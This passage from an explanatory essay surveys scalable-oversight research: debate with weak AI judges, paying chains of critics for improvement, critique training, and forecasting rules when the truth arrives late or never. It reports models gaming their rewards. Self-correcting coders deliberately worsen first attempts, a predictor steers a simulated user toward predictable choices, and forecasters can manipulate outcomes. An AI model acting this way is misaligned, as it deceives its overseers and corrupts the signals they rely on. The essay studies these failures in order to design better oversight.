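| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success: the reviewer has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the reviewer's claims. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

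In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe how this worked in two programming problems. In one, the author's program accepted inputs that had no solution. The reviewer supplied a small example, which the judge worked through before changing its verdict. In the other, the reviewer correctly pointed out that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge replied that the code handled zero as a special case, but the code had no such case.

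In the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict in 94 to 99 percent of cases when all later replies were left out. This is encouraging for chains in which each critic acts only once, but it is weaker evidence about training, where later replies may matter more, as they did for Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge. A reader commenting on *When does debate help a weak judge?* noted that the reviewer and judge in each pairing came from the same family of models, so they might overlook the same faults. The same concern applies to a chain of similar critics.

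In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment examined whether a reviewer needs an incentive or whether asking for criticism is enough. For each of 28 questions in programming, logic and formal mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. The researchers didn't train any models, but imitated the effect of training by selecting the solutions that did best with a weaker judge and the critiques that did the most damage.

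On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding an ordinary critique removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference on any of the three kinds of question, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

Kenton and colleagues got a different result in preliminary training runs. Reviewers that stayed fixed while the author trained were no better than no reviewer, and some were worse. A likely reason is that an author in training has thousands of chances to learn what a fixed reviewer misses, whereas Arcadia Alignment only chose among existing solutions. Rewarding critics may therefore matter more when the system they review is also learning.

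Human judges may benefit from debate where AI judges don't. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a clear improvement but not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Hearing from a single adviser that argued for one of the statements didn't help.

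Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that decline could be due to chance. Combining several people's judgements by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, but no method of combining AI judges produced a significant gain.

### Measuring whether honesty pays

A judge's accuracy can be a misleading way to compare such methods. If a judge believed everything a model told it, and the model happened to be honest, the judge would be very accurate without any oversight. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, therefore measure how much more a model earns by arguing for the truth:

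**agent score difference = ln(judge's probability for the true answer when the model argues for it) − ln(judge's probability for the false answer when the model argues for that)**

If an honest model convinces the judge with 80 percent probability and a lying one with 60 percent, the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities is 0.29. The difference is zero for a judge who believes everything.

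Researchers tested debate on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models as the debaters, some of which had calculators. On a quadratic version of the measure, which has a maximum of 2, debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, compared with 1.24 for a judge working alone and 1.23 for a judge that read one argument for one side. When the judge could question a single adviser, the score fell to between 0.28 and 0.37, apparently because the conversation gave the adviser more opportunity to mislead. Debate's lead over the judge working alone is small, and the test used only one judge model and easy problems.

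Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues list market making among the methods that their benchmark could evaluate, but they didn't test it. None of these studies compares debate with a chain of critics paid for improvement, and nobody else seems to have published such a comparison. Researchers could use the benchmark to make one when the score is a judge's opinion. They would run the chain once with a critic that tries to improve the answer and once with a critic that tries to damage it, then compare what the two critics earn. The test would be pointless with an answer key, because the better revision would earn more by definition.

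## How does it compare with training critics directly?

Critique training adjusts a model to make it better at finding or correcting faults. One possible reward is the improvement in the answer's score. In experiments so far, this reward has made critics cautious without teaching them to tell right answers from wrong ones. A chain depends on this ability, because a critic without it loses money by revising answers that were already right.

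### Rewarding the critique itself

Early work trained critics by imitation instead of with rewards. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models on critiques that people had written of short summaries. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people working alone. A model asked for a critique would produce one even for a perfect summary, so the researchers also trained it to judge whether a summary had any flaws.

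OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a critic for computer code, using human ratings (McAleese, Pokorny et al., *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then rated several critiques of it. A second model learned to predict the ratings, and its predictions became the critic's reward. The planted bugs gave the raters something definite to look for, and critics trained without them did much worse.

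Raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also invented more. McAleese and colleagues added a search step with an adjustable bonus for length, so that an overseer could choose how many invented bugs to accept for each real one. They couldn't say which balance was best, because testing each setting would have required a separate round of data collection and training.

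In a chain, a critic's pay depends on how much its revision changes the score. Suppose a critic revises the refund code, making 6 more tests pass by fixing two real faults but breaking 2 tests by "fixing" an imaginary one. It earns $4 for the net gain of 4 tests. However, an unnecessary change that affects no test doesn't reduce its pay.

### Rewarding the revision that follows

A trainer with an answer key can skip the ratings and look at what happens after the critique. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, had one model answer a mathematics problem and a critic write a verdict on the answer, with advice. The first model then revised its answer. Only the critic learned, and the researchers tried three rewards for it:

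- **Final answer:** 1 if the revised answer is right, otherwise 0.
- **Improvement:** the revised answer's score minus the original's, as in a chain.
- **Correction bonus:** 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, otherwise 0.

With the final-answer and improvement rewards, critics became too conservative. They turned fewer right answers into wrong ones but got little better at correcting wrong answers. With the correction bonus, critics corrected more wrong answers but did not reliably stop turning right answers into wrong ones.

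An invented example suggests why. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. When a critic asks for a revision, half of the wrong answers become right and a quarter of the right ones become wrong. The table compares the total rewards for three critics. The third can tell right answers from wrong ones 90 percent of the time and asks for a revision only when it thinks the answer is wrong.

| Critic's behaviour | Right afterwards | Final answer | Improvement | Correction bonus |
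|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves every answer alone | 80 | 80 | 0 | 16.0 |
| Has every answer revised | 70 | 70 | −10 | 22.0 |
| Judges first, 90% accurate | 87 | 87 | 7 | 24.6 |

The final-answer and improvement rewards favour the same behaviour, because they always differ by 80, the number of answers that were right at the start. Under either reward, a critic with no judgement scores highest by leaving every answer unchanged. Under the correction bonus, it scores higher by revising every answer, because spoiling a right answer lowers its reward so little.

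All three rewards are highest for the critic that judges first, but none depends directly on its verdict. If a critic wrongly calls an answer faulty and the other model ignores it, the critic's reward is no lower than if it had been right. If it correctly rejects an answer that the other model then fails to repair, it gets no reward for being right. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, each reward made the critic better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

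### Teaching the verdict first

Their solution was to train the critic in two stages. In the first, it gets a reward of 1 if its verdict on the original answer matches the answer key, regardless of the revision. In the second, it gets 1 if the revised answer is right, plus 0.2 if its verdict is right. A penalty for drifting from the first-stage model helps it keep judging accurately while it learns to give useful advice.

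The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The middle column shows results for CTRL, an earlier method that rewards the critic only for the revision. Training used problems like those in the first three tests, but none like those in SVAMP and TheoremQA.

| Test | No critic | CTRL | Two-stage training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7 | 53.9 | 58.4 |
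| GSM8K | 75.7 | 81.4 | 87.7 |
| AQuA | 63.4 | 65.0 | 65.8 |
| SVAMP | 80.3 | 85.1 | 89.7 |
| TheoremQA | 19.4 | 21.1 | 21.4 |

The paper's main results are average gains of 9.02 percentage points on familiar kinds of problems and 5.70 points on unfamiliar ones, compared with the model working without a critic. CTRL gained 5.1 and 3.3 points on the same measure, so the two-stage method adds 3.9 and 2.5 points. The critic's judgement improved more. On MATH, its verdicts were right 85.2 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for CTRL.

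Xi and colleagues also tried the improvement reward in the second stage, on a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. Accuracy was 48.2 percent on MATH and 53.9 percent on AQuA, compared with 48.6 and 56.7 percent when they rewarded the final answer. They suggest that rewarding the final answer works better because it matches what the tests measure. But both rewards favour the same behaviour, so the difference may come from chance or from details of the training. In either case, the critic kept nearly all the judgement it had learned in the first stage.

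### Paying for one confirmed flaw

All of these rewards need an answer key. Checking everything in a biography or a large program can take too much work. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the critic names a single point on which the answer probably fails, such as a date or a test case, and an external validator checks only that point. If the flaw is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the writer gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

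In one experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to write eight-sentence biographies, and the validator checked the disputed facts against Wikipedia. The share of correct facts rose from 65.3 to 88.9 percent. A rival method that checked every fact reached 86.7 percent but needed 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for this method. On programming problems, the method did slightly better than training on complete sets of tests, averaging 53.2 against 52.3, and ran 97.5 percent fewer test cases.

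The validator has to be reliable. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the writer ended up slightly less accurate than before training. The critic also has to keep learning. With a fixed critic, a smaller writer had about the same share of correct facts as with a trained one, but did so by writing less. Its biographies averaged 17.8 correct facts, compared with 21.6 with the trained critic. On programming problems, the share of the fixed critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42 to 34 percent as the writer learned what the critic usually missed.

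Like debate, this reward suits a critic that can find a fault but not fix it, and the overseer doesn't have to score whole answers. But the critic gets the same reward for pointing out a misspelt name as for pointing out a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime. If the answer is flawless, the critic gets no reward whatever it does, so it has no reason to report that the answer is fine.

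### Do critiques of critiques help?

If checking a critique is easier than writing one, an overseer might use a chain of critics, each judging the critics before it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this first on people. Thirty-two graduates worked on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some answered directly, others saw two answers and wrote a critique with an answer of their own, and others did the same after also seeing two critiques.

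The people who saw critiques benefited from much more work, so Wen and colleagues also combined several direct answers, or several critiques, by voting. The last three columns of the table show results for about the same total effort.

| Questions | One answer | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
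| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Critiques of critiques were better than single answers on every set. They beat a vote among ordinary critiques by an average of only 1.6 points, or one question in 64, and most of that gain came from mathematics.

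The results were less consistent when people judged AI output on harder questions. Wen and colleagues used two models and two tests. In the four combinations, seeing the models' critiques as well as their answers changed people's accuracy by 3.1, 1.6, 7.8 and −3.1 points. Adding another layer of critiques lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations.

When models did all the work, critiques at any level rarely beat the first answers. Given two right answers, Gemma 2 9B ended up with a wrong one 36 percent of the time. Qwen2.5 14B did so less than 2 percent of the time, but when both answers were wrong, it found the right one only 1 percent of the time. In a chain that rewarded improvement, Gemma would lose reward when the earlier answers were right, and Qwen would gain almost none when they were wrong. These models were not specially trained as critics, so the results may be weak evidence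 about critics that a trainer has rewarded for their judgement.

### When one model writes both attempts

One way to train a model to correct its own work is to reward the difference between its first and second attempts. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, during training, the model often increased this difference by making its first attempt worse. Copies of one model could do the same at the start of a chain.

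Cho and colleagues therefore used this reward, in which each score is the share of tests passed:

**reward = second score − ½ × first score**

Two perfect attempts now earn 0.5 instead of 0, which weakens the incentive to fail first. But a model that could succeed immediately can still earn 1, twice as much, by failing every test at first and then passing them all.

The trick did not become dominant in the experiments. After training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 45.0 percent of basic Python problems on the first attempt and 54.2 percent on the second. It corrected 11.0 percent of all programs and broke 1.8 percent. Without training, the same base model using a popular prompting method corrected 2.8 percent and broke 8.4 percent, so its average reward in a chain would have been negative. The experiments used small models and only two attempts, and a more capable model might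 learn to exploit the remaining incentive.

Cho and colleagues also compared giving credit for each test passed with giving credit only for passing them all. Giving credit for each test raised second-attempt accuracy from 51.2 to 54.2 percent, and the model's revisions caused fewer previously passing tests to fail. A chain that gives credit per test has the same advantage.

Other training methods reward both progress and the final result. In *ReflexiCoder*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026) reward a model for ending with code that passes every test. They also reward each revision that raises the score and penalize each one that lowers it. The model gets a bonus for leaving perfect code unchanged and a penalty for leaving faulty code unchanged.

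Removing these extra amounts lowered the model's success rate on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, from 52.2 to 39.2 percent. On three other tests, it fell by 0.3 to 3.2 points. However, these figures are for the model's first answers, before it was asked to revise them. Asking it to review its work added at most 1.9 points, so the training seems to have improved the model's programming more than its ability to critique.

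The rewards also don't add up to the final score minus the initial score, because later revisions count for more. With two revisions, the weights are 0.45 and 0.55, so breaking perfect code and then repairing it gives a small positive total. The bonus for leaving perfect code unchanged has to outweigh that total.

*MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains models to write code that reproduces a chart, describes a simpler bonus. The model receives a fixed amount whenever its second attempt beats its first, however small the improvement. In the paper's experiments, training worked best when the main reward depended only on the final attempt.

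### Paying critics to leave a right answer alone

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) encountered a different problem with improvement rewards in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*. In their system, several AI models answer the same question, and each can consult another before revising its answer. A program learns from the results which model to consult. If it learned only from improvement, consulting a reliable model about an answer that was already right would earn no reward, and neither would consulting a useless model about a wrong answer that stayed wrong.

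They therefore average the improvement with the new score:

**blended reward = ½ × (new score − old score) + ½ × new score**

This equals the new score minus half the old one, the same formula that Cho and colleagues use for two attempts. Applied to the three critics who revised the refund code in the first example, it gives these payments:

| Critic | Tests passed | Improvement | Blended reward |
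|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 → 75 | $15 | $45.00 |
| 2 | 75 → 65 | −$10 | $27.50 |
| 3 | 65 → 85 | $20 | $52.50 |
| Overseer's bill | | $25 | $125.00 |

Critic 2 now earns $27.50 for making the code worse, which is still $10 less than the $37.50 it would have earned by leaving the code alone. For a critic with one turn, the blended reward changes how much it earns but not which revision earns it the most.

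The overseer's bill changes much more, because the new scores don't cancel:

**total = ½ × (last score − starting score) + ½ × (sum of the scores of all revised answers)**

If three hundred more critics looked at the final code and left it unchanged, they would collect $42.50 each, or $12,750 in total, whereas under the improvement rule they would collect nothing.

When a critic has two turns, the blended reward does give it a reason to submit a fix promptly. Suppose the code passes 60 tests, the critic knows how to make 10 more pass, and nobody else acts between its turns. If it submits the fix at once, it earns $40 and then $35. If it waits until its second turn, it earns $30 and then $40, which is $5 less in total. Under the improvement rule it would earn $10 either way.

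But critics earn most of this money just for taking a turn. A critic that never read the code would receive the same $42.50 as one that spent hours confirming it was sound, so checking earns nothing extra. The engineer could charge each critic half the current score to take part. That would stop critics from collecting money for idle turns, but it would also reduce the blended reward to the ordinary improvement payment.

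Choi and colleagues had a good reason to use absolute scores, because their program needed to learn which models were reliable. An overseer can measure reliability separately, without changing the critics' rewards, by recording how often each critic leaves correct answers alone.

### Which parts a chain could replace

When the overseer has tests or an answer key, rewarding critics for improvement could replace human ratings of critiques and special bonuses for corrections. It penalises invented faults that lead to harmful changes, and nobody has to decide how many points to give for correcting a wrong answer versus leaving a right one alone. Planted bugs would still be useful, because the original code shows what a good repair looks like.

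The experiments give less reason to expect that rewarding critics only for improvement could replace training them on verdicts. A critic has to recognise when an answer should be left unchanged, and Xi and colleagues got better results by teaching this directly. An overseer could first train critics to judge answers, then reward them for improving answers while continuing to check their verdicts.

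She could also pay for verdicts with Hanson's rule, by running a second chain that forecasts whether the current answer is right. Suppose the forecast is 80 percent and *b* is $100. A critic checks the answer, finds no fault and raises the forecast to 95 percent. It earns $17.19 if the answer is right and loses $138.63 if it is wrong. If 95 percent is its honest estimate, it expects to earn $9.40. A critic that hasn't checked the answer has no reason to move the forecast.

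The overseer could pay at most $22.31 for confirming a right answer. She would have to freeze the answer while critics forecast, because a later revision could make an honest verdict wrong. She would also need to find out eventually whether the answer was right.

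## What breaks when the truth arrives late?

Critics value a late payment less than an immediate one, so delay alone weakens their incentive to improve on the previous answer but doesn't reverse it. Delay does more harm when the overseer pays in advance and can't take back mistaken payments. It also causes a problem if she acts on an answer before she can score it, because critics can then influence which truth she will see.

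### What a week or three years costs

Suppose the company's auditors will check how each version of the refund code handles the same 100 refunds, and the engineer pays a dollar for each correct one. The starting code handles 60 correctly. A firm that rents out a critic could spend $10 on a revision that it expects to gain $15. It could also earn 20 percent a year on its money elsewhere, so a dollar due in three years is worth 1 ÷ 1.2³, or about 58 cents, today. Call this value *d*. The firm will take part only if:

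***d* × expected improvement ≥ cost of the work + (1 − *d*) × deposit**

The last term is there because the deposit earns nothing until settlement. Here is the calculation for a $60 deposit:

| | One week | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| Value today of the expected $15 | $14.95 | $8.68 |
| Cost of the work | −$10.00 | −$10.00 |
| Cost of locking up $60 | −$0.21 | −$25.28 |
| Net gain | $4.74 | −$26.60 |

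With a three-year wait, the firm would need to expect an improvement of about $61 to break even, but only $40 is available. The engineer can solve this by paying 20 percent interest on both deposits and earnings.

Without a deposit, delay shrinks gains and losses alike, so an honest forecast still earns the most. But outside benefits may arrive before the score is settled. In the earlier example, a contractor paid the critic $1 for every percentage point, and the critic did best by raising its forecast from 50 to about 71 percent. If the contractor pays immediately and the score is settled three years later, the critic does best by reporting about 79 percent.

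The market form distorts even honest forecasts, because the money a critic pays for its shares is tied up until the payout. A critic that assigns a 95 percent chance to a payout of $1 in three years will pay only 55 cents for it now, so it stops buying when the forecast reaches 55 percent. If the forecast opens at 50 percent, a critic that assigns a 70 percent chance won't buy at all.

The model that made a revision may also have been replaced before the result arrives. A firm can still collect the money or pay the debt if it is still in business, but a trainer can only use the old record to train a successor, which may make different mistakes. Feedback also becomes scarce. A trainer who waits three years for each result can complete one round of revision, scoring and retraining in the time that weekly results would allow about 156.

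### Paying in advance

The engineer could instead pay at once, based on a forecast of the improvement the auditors will eventually find. Whenever the forecast changes, she pays or collects the difference, and she makes a final correction at settlement.

Critic 2 stored amounts in cents and unknowingly broke the tax report. Suppose a forecasting model first values critic 2's revision at $12, then at $15 after six months with no visible problems. The tax report then comes out wrong, and the real improvement turns out to be −$5.

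| Event | Estimated improvement | Payment to critic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Revision submitted | $12 | $12 |
| Six months without trouble | $15 | $3 |
| Settlement | −$5 | −$20 |
| Total | | −$5 |

The estimates cancel, whatever they were:

**12 + (15 − 12) + (−5 − 15) = −5**

This works only if the engineer can collect the $20. If she can't, critic 2 keeps $15 for a harmful revision, and critics earn the most by getting high forecasts from the forecasting model. A deposit would have to cover the advance as well as the real damage. She could withhold the $15 as security, but then she hasn't paid it in advance. Advances therefore suit a firm that has other assets, or that expects enough future work to pay its debts.

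She must also charge interest on corrections. Otherwise, a firm that receives $15 for a worthless revision and repays the money three years later has had an interest-free loan, a benefit worth $6.32.

Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, uses the same arithmetic. A system predicts how a long task will end, and after each step it adjusts its earlier prediction towards the later one. Without discounting or rewards along the way, the changes in prediction and the final correction add up to the actual result minus the first prediction. The predictions improve because the system finishes the task many times. A model that forecasts three-year outcomes can rarely be checked against one, so it will learn mostly from cases that settle quickly and may miss faults that take years to appear.

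Hubinger argued in 2026 that markets give early signals about outcomes, since someone with a good idea can raise money from investors before it has been shown to work. He suggested doing the same for AI through his market-making proposal, which rewards ideas that change a forecast. But investors lose their own money if the idea fails, and an overseer who gives rewards early and can't take them back bears a similar risk.

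### A biased forecaster rewards agreement

A forecasting model that overvalues every version by $10 does no harm, because the error cancels when the engineer subtracts one estimate from another. The harm comes from errors that differ between versions:

**advance = real improvement + error on the new version − error on the old version**

If the model overvalues code with long comments by $4, critics can earn $4 by adding comments.

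The same thing happens when critics submit forecasts. Suppose the question is whether the code will pass an audit in three years. The chain's forecast is 50 percent, a critic believes 40, and the engineer's forecasting model gives 70. She uses the logarithmic rule with *b* at $100 and pays each critic in advance its expected earnings under the model's forecast.

| Critic's report | Advance | Critic's own estimate of its final payment |
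|---|---|---|
| 40% | −$10.15 | $2.01 |
| 70% | $8.23 | −$17.19 |

If the engineer will collect the correction, the critic does best by reporting 40 percent. If she won't, the critic loses money by disagreeing with the model and earns money by agreeing. This is especially damaging when the critic has information the model lacks, because that is when the engineer most needs the critic's answer.

### When only the chosen option reveals its result

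With tests, the engineer can score every version. But if the score depends on what happens to real customers and she launches only the last version, she will never learn how the others would have done. She then can't calculate any critic's payment, because each payment depends on the scores of two versions.

Forecasts have a similar problem when they guide a choice. In the decision markets that Hanson proposed in 1999, the overseer picks one option, pays forecasters for improving the forecast for that option, and cancels the payments for the other options.

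Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show how this can go wrong. A company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever seems more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts are 67 percent for solar and 40 percent for wind. The last expert to report agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 33 percent. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing, because the wind forecast hasn't improved. If the expert also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment. The expert then earns an average of $22 for correcting the solar forecast, under the quadratic rule with *b* at $100.

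Paying for the whole score instead of the improvement creates a different incentive. Suppose one option has a 50 percent chance of success and the other has a 25 percent chance. The 25 percent option is easier to predict, so an accurate forecast of it has a higher expected logarithmic score (−0.56 versus −0.69). A lone forecaster can therefore gain by claiming that the better option has only a 20 percent chance.

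Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) explains their result for symmetric scoring rules, which don't depend on which outcomes are good or bad. If a decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no such rule can guarantee that she gets the option she would really prefer.

Chen, Kash and colleagues restore honesty in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* by randomising the decision. The decision maker gives every option some chance of being chosen and, as with random audits, divides the payment by the chosen option's chance. Suppose the company chooses wind with 90 percent probability and solar with 10 percent. The expert that corrects the solar forecast now earns an average of $222 if the company chooses solar, and nothing otherwise. This averages $22 overall, however likely the company is to choose solar, so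 the expert gains nothing by lying about wind.

However, randomising means the company must sometimes take an option it believes is worse. Chen and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable if every forecast is to be strictly honest, and that the most the decision maker might have to pay grows without limit as the chance of choosing an option approaches zero. Randomising is more practical for many small decisions than for one large one. The engineer could send a small random share of orders through each earlier version of the refund code, though some customers might then be paid twice.

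Chen and colleagues also consider asking one expert to recommend an option in return for a share of the profit. The company can then follow the advice every time. But the company needs a suitable measure of how good each outcome is, and dividing the credit among several experts remains an open problem.

### Setting two forecasters against each other

Hudson avoids randomising by using two forecasters. Each predicts the result of every option, and the overseer scores both on the option she takes:

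**payment to A = score of A's forecast − score of B's forecast**

B receives the same amount with the sign reversed. Steering her towards a more predictable option no longer helps, because it raises both scores equally.

Suppose both forecasters know that wind has a 40 percent chance of making a profit and solar has a 33 percent chance. The company uses the more favourable of the two forecasts for each option. If A claims that wind has no chance, the company still sees B's 40 percent and chooses wind, and A pays B $32 on average. If A instead claims that solar has a 67 percent chance, the company chooses solar, and A pays B $22 on average. Even if both were understating wind, either could gain by switching to the truth.

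Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the overseer takes the best option and both forecasts for it are honest. He also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve that result. Forecasters have less reason to be accurate about options she doesn't take. They expect to earn nothing in equilibrium, so a hired forecaster would need a separate fee.

A critic in a chain is also paid its own score minus somebody else's, yet the expert in the energy example had a reason to lie. Hudson assumes that both forecasters know the truth, so neither can profit from the other's mistakes. In the energy example, however, the existing solar forecast was wrong, so the expert wanted the company to choose solar in order to profit from the error.

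If B really believed that solar had a 67 percent chance, the company would choose solar even though A was honest, and A would collect $22 from B. Hudson suggests studying differences in information in future work.

In Hudson's experiment, a model predicted the results of eight possible actions in an artificial environment, and a simulated user chose among them. The training deliberately let the model learn from its influence on the choice. Without the joint rule, the model became more accurate about the chosen actions but less accurate overall, because it steered the user towards predictable actions, and the user's results stopped improving early. Accuracy and the user's results both kept rising with the joint rule. Training two slightly different predictions from one model against each other also removed manipulation the model had already learned, and worked faster than only removing the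 incentive.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can influence the outcome even when the overseer has no options to choose between. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper that publishes an AI system's forecast of a bank run, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. In the paper's formula, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all accurate, because publishing any one of them makes the probability of a run equal to the forecast.

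The next table uses the quadratic rule with *b* set to $100. The last column is for the case where the previous forecast was 10 percent and the newspaper publishes the critic's new one.

| Published forecast | Real chance of a run | Average payment for whole score | Average payment for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% | $82.00 | $0 |
| 60% | 60.0% | $52.00 | $50.00 |
| 90% | 90.0% | $82.00 | $128.00 |
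| 100% | 94.6% | $89.20 | $142.56 |

Under either payment, the critic does best by announcing that a run is certain, which makes one very likely. The incentive to do this is much stronger when the critic is paid for improvement. Hanson's argument for honesty relies on the critic being unable to change the old forecast's score. Here the critic can make that score much worse by causing a run, which the old forecast gave a low probability. Another critic could then earn $162 on average by moving the forecast back to 10 percent, so whether the bank has a run may depend on who reports last.

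Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule can reward an inaccurate forecast in this way, even when an accurate one exists. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never accurate. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common. If the forecaster's influence is limited, a specially designed rule can make the best report on a yes-or-no question as close to accurate as the overseer likes, but no rule can do this for questions with three or more outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model with audits.

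Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. In an example from Hudson, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. One kind of patient has a 90 percent risk without the extra care and a 20 percent risk with it. A forecast above 70 percent therefore lowers the risk to 20 percent, while a forecast of 70 percent or less leaves it at 90. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70 percent, so the patient gets no extra care.

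The natural solution is to ask for two forecasts, one with the extra care and one without. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) works out when this succeeds. Unless the forecast is conditional on factors that account for all of its influence on the outcome, an overseer who knows only which factors influence which cannot be sure that an accurate forecast exists.

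But an accurate forecast may still not earn the highest score. If the forecaster honestly reports a 90 percent risk without the extra care and a 20 percent risk with it, the patient gets the care and the expected quadratic score is 0.68. If the forecaster instead claims that the extra care would raise the risk above 90 percent, the hospital withholds the care and the expected score rises to 0.82. Hudson's joint rule removes this advantage if both forecasters know the real risks.

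Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the gap between the forecast and the probabilities it brings about. An ordinary proper score also rewards predictable outcomes, and this reward creates the incentive to manipulate. For a yes-or-no question, the overseer can estimate the squared gap by multiplying the forecast's errors in two independent cases. A hospital could do this because it has many similar patients, but a newspaper could not because it can observe a given bank only once.

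### When the report decides what gets approved

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* examines the case where an overseer also uses a critic's forecast to decide whether to let the critic act. Suppose each critic reports the chance that its version of the refund code will work, and the engineer wants to launch any version with at least a 40 percent chance. She scores the reports with a quadratic rule, so a misreport costs the critic, on average, $1,000 times the square of the error. A launch is worth $90 to the critic.

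If she launches everything reported at 40 percent or more, a critic whose code has a 30 percent chance will report 40 percent, because the lie costs it $10 and earns it $90. The paper proves that any rule that separates good versions from bad ones gives some critics a reason to misreport, because approval under such a rule has to depend nonlinearly on the report.

Its remedy is to expect the exaggeration and raise the threshold. A launch is worth $90 to a critic, so one who believes the chance is exactly 40 percent would go as far as claiming 70 percent, which costs it $1,000 × 0.3² = $90. The engineer should therefore require 70 percent. Each cell below shows what a critic reports and what the engineer does.

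| Real chance | Bar at 40% | Bar at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5%, rejected | 5%, rejected |
| 30% | 40%, launched | 30%, rejected |
| 50% | 50%, launched | 70%, launched |
| 80% | 80%, launched | 80%, launched |

With the higher bar, she makes the right decision every time, although many of the reports are false. Critics whose code has a chance between 40 and 70 percent all claim 70, so that number isn't a reliable probability estimate. Instead of using a sudden cutoff, she could let the chance of approval rise steadily from zero at 55 percent to certainty at 70, but a slower rise would lead to mistakes.

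To set the bar, she needs to know what a launch is worth to the critic, but not how common good versions are. If a launch is really worth $160, critics with only a 30 percent chance will claim 70. If it is worth more than $360, a critic below her threshold can profit even by claiming 100 percent, so no bar works under the quadratic rule. The logarithmic rule always allows a bar that works, because its penalty for false certainty has no limit.

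Delaying the penalty for exaggeration makes it a weaker deterrent. If the critic benefits from the launch now but isn't scored for three years, the firm from the first example would count only 58 percent of the penalty. The engineer would have to raise the bar to about 79 percent, and no bar would work for a launch worth more than $208. All these figures assume that she eventually scores every report. If she never launches the rejected versions, she may not find out whether they would have worked, and she would have to calculate the bar differently.

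## What breaks when the truth never arrives?

If the truth never arrives, the overseer's total payment is still capped, because the intermediate scores cancel out no matter which standard the overseer uses. But that standard could be wrong, so nothing ties the payments to right answers. Researchers have proposed substitutes for the truth, including a later forecast, the answers of other critics, and a collection of evidence. The guarantees for these substitutes depend on assumptions that copies of one AI model can easily violate.

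Some questions can never be settled by waiting. Suppose the company moved all its customers to the new refund code last year, and the engineer wants to know whether it would have lost fewer customers with the old code. Nobody can rerun the year to find out. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) gives the similar example of whether Hillary Clinton would have won the 2016 US election without Russian interference.

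### A capped bill for any answer at all

Suppose critics forecast the chance that the answer to the engineer's question is "yes". The forecast opens at 50 percent, and she uses the logarithmic rule with *b* at $100. Since no event will settle the question, she treats the chain's last forecast as the truth. If that forecast gives "yes" a probability of *r*, each critic receives:

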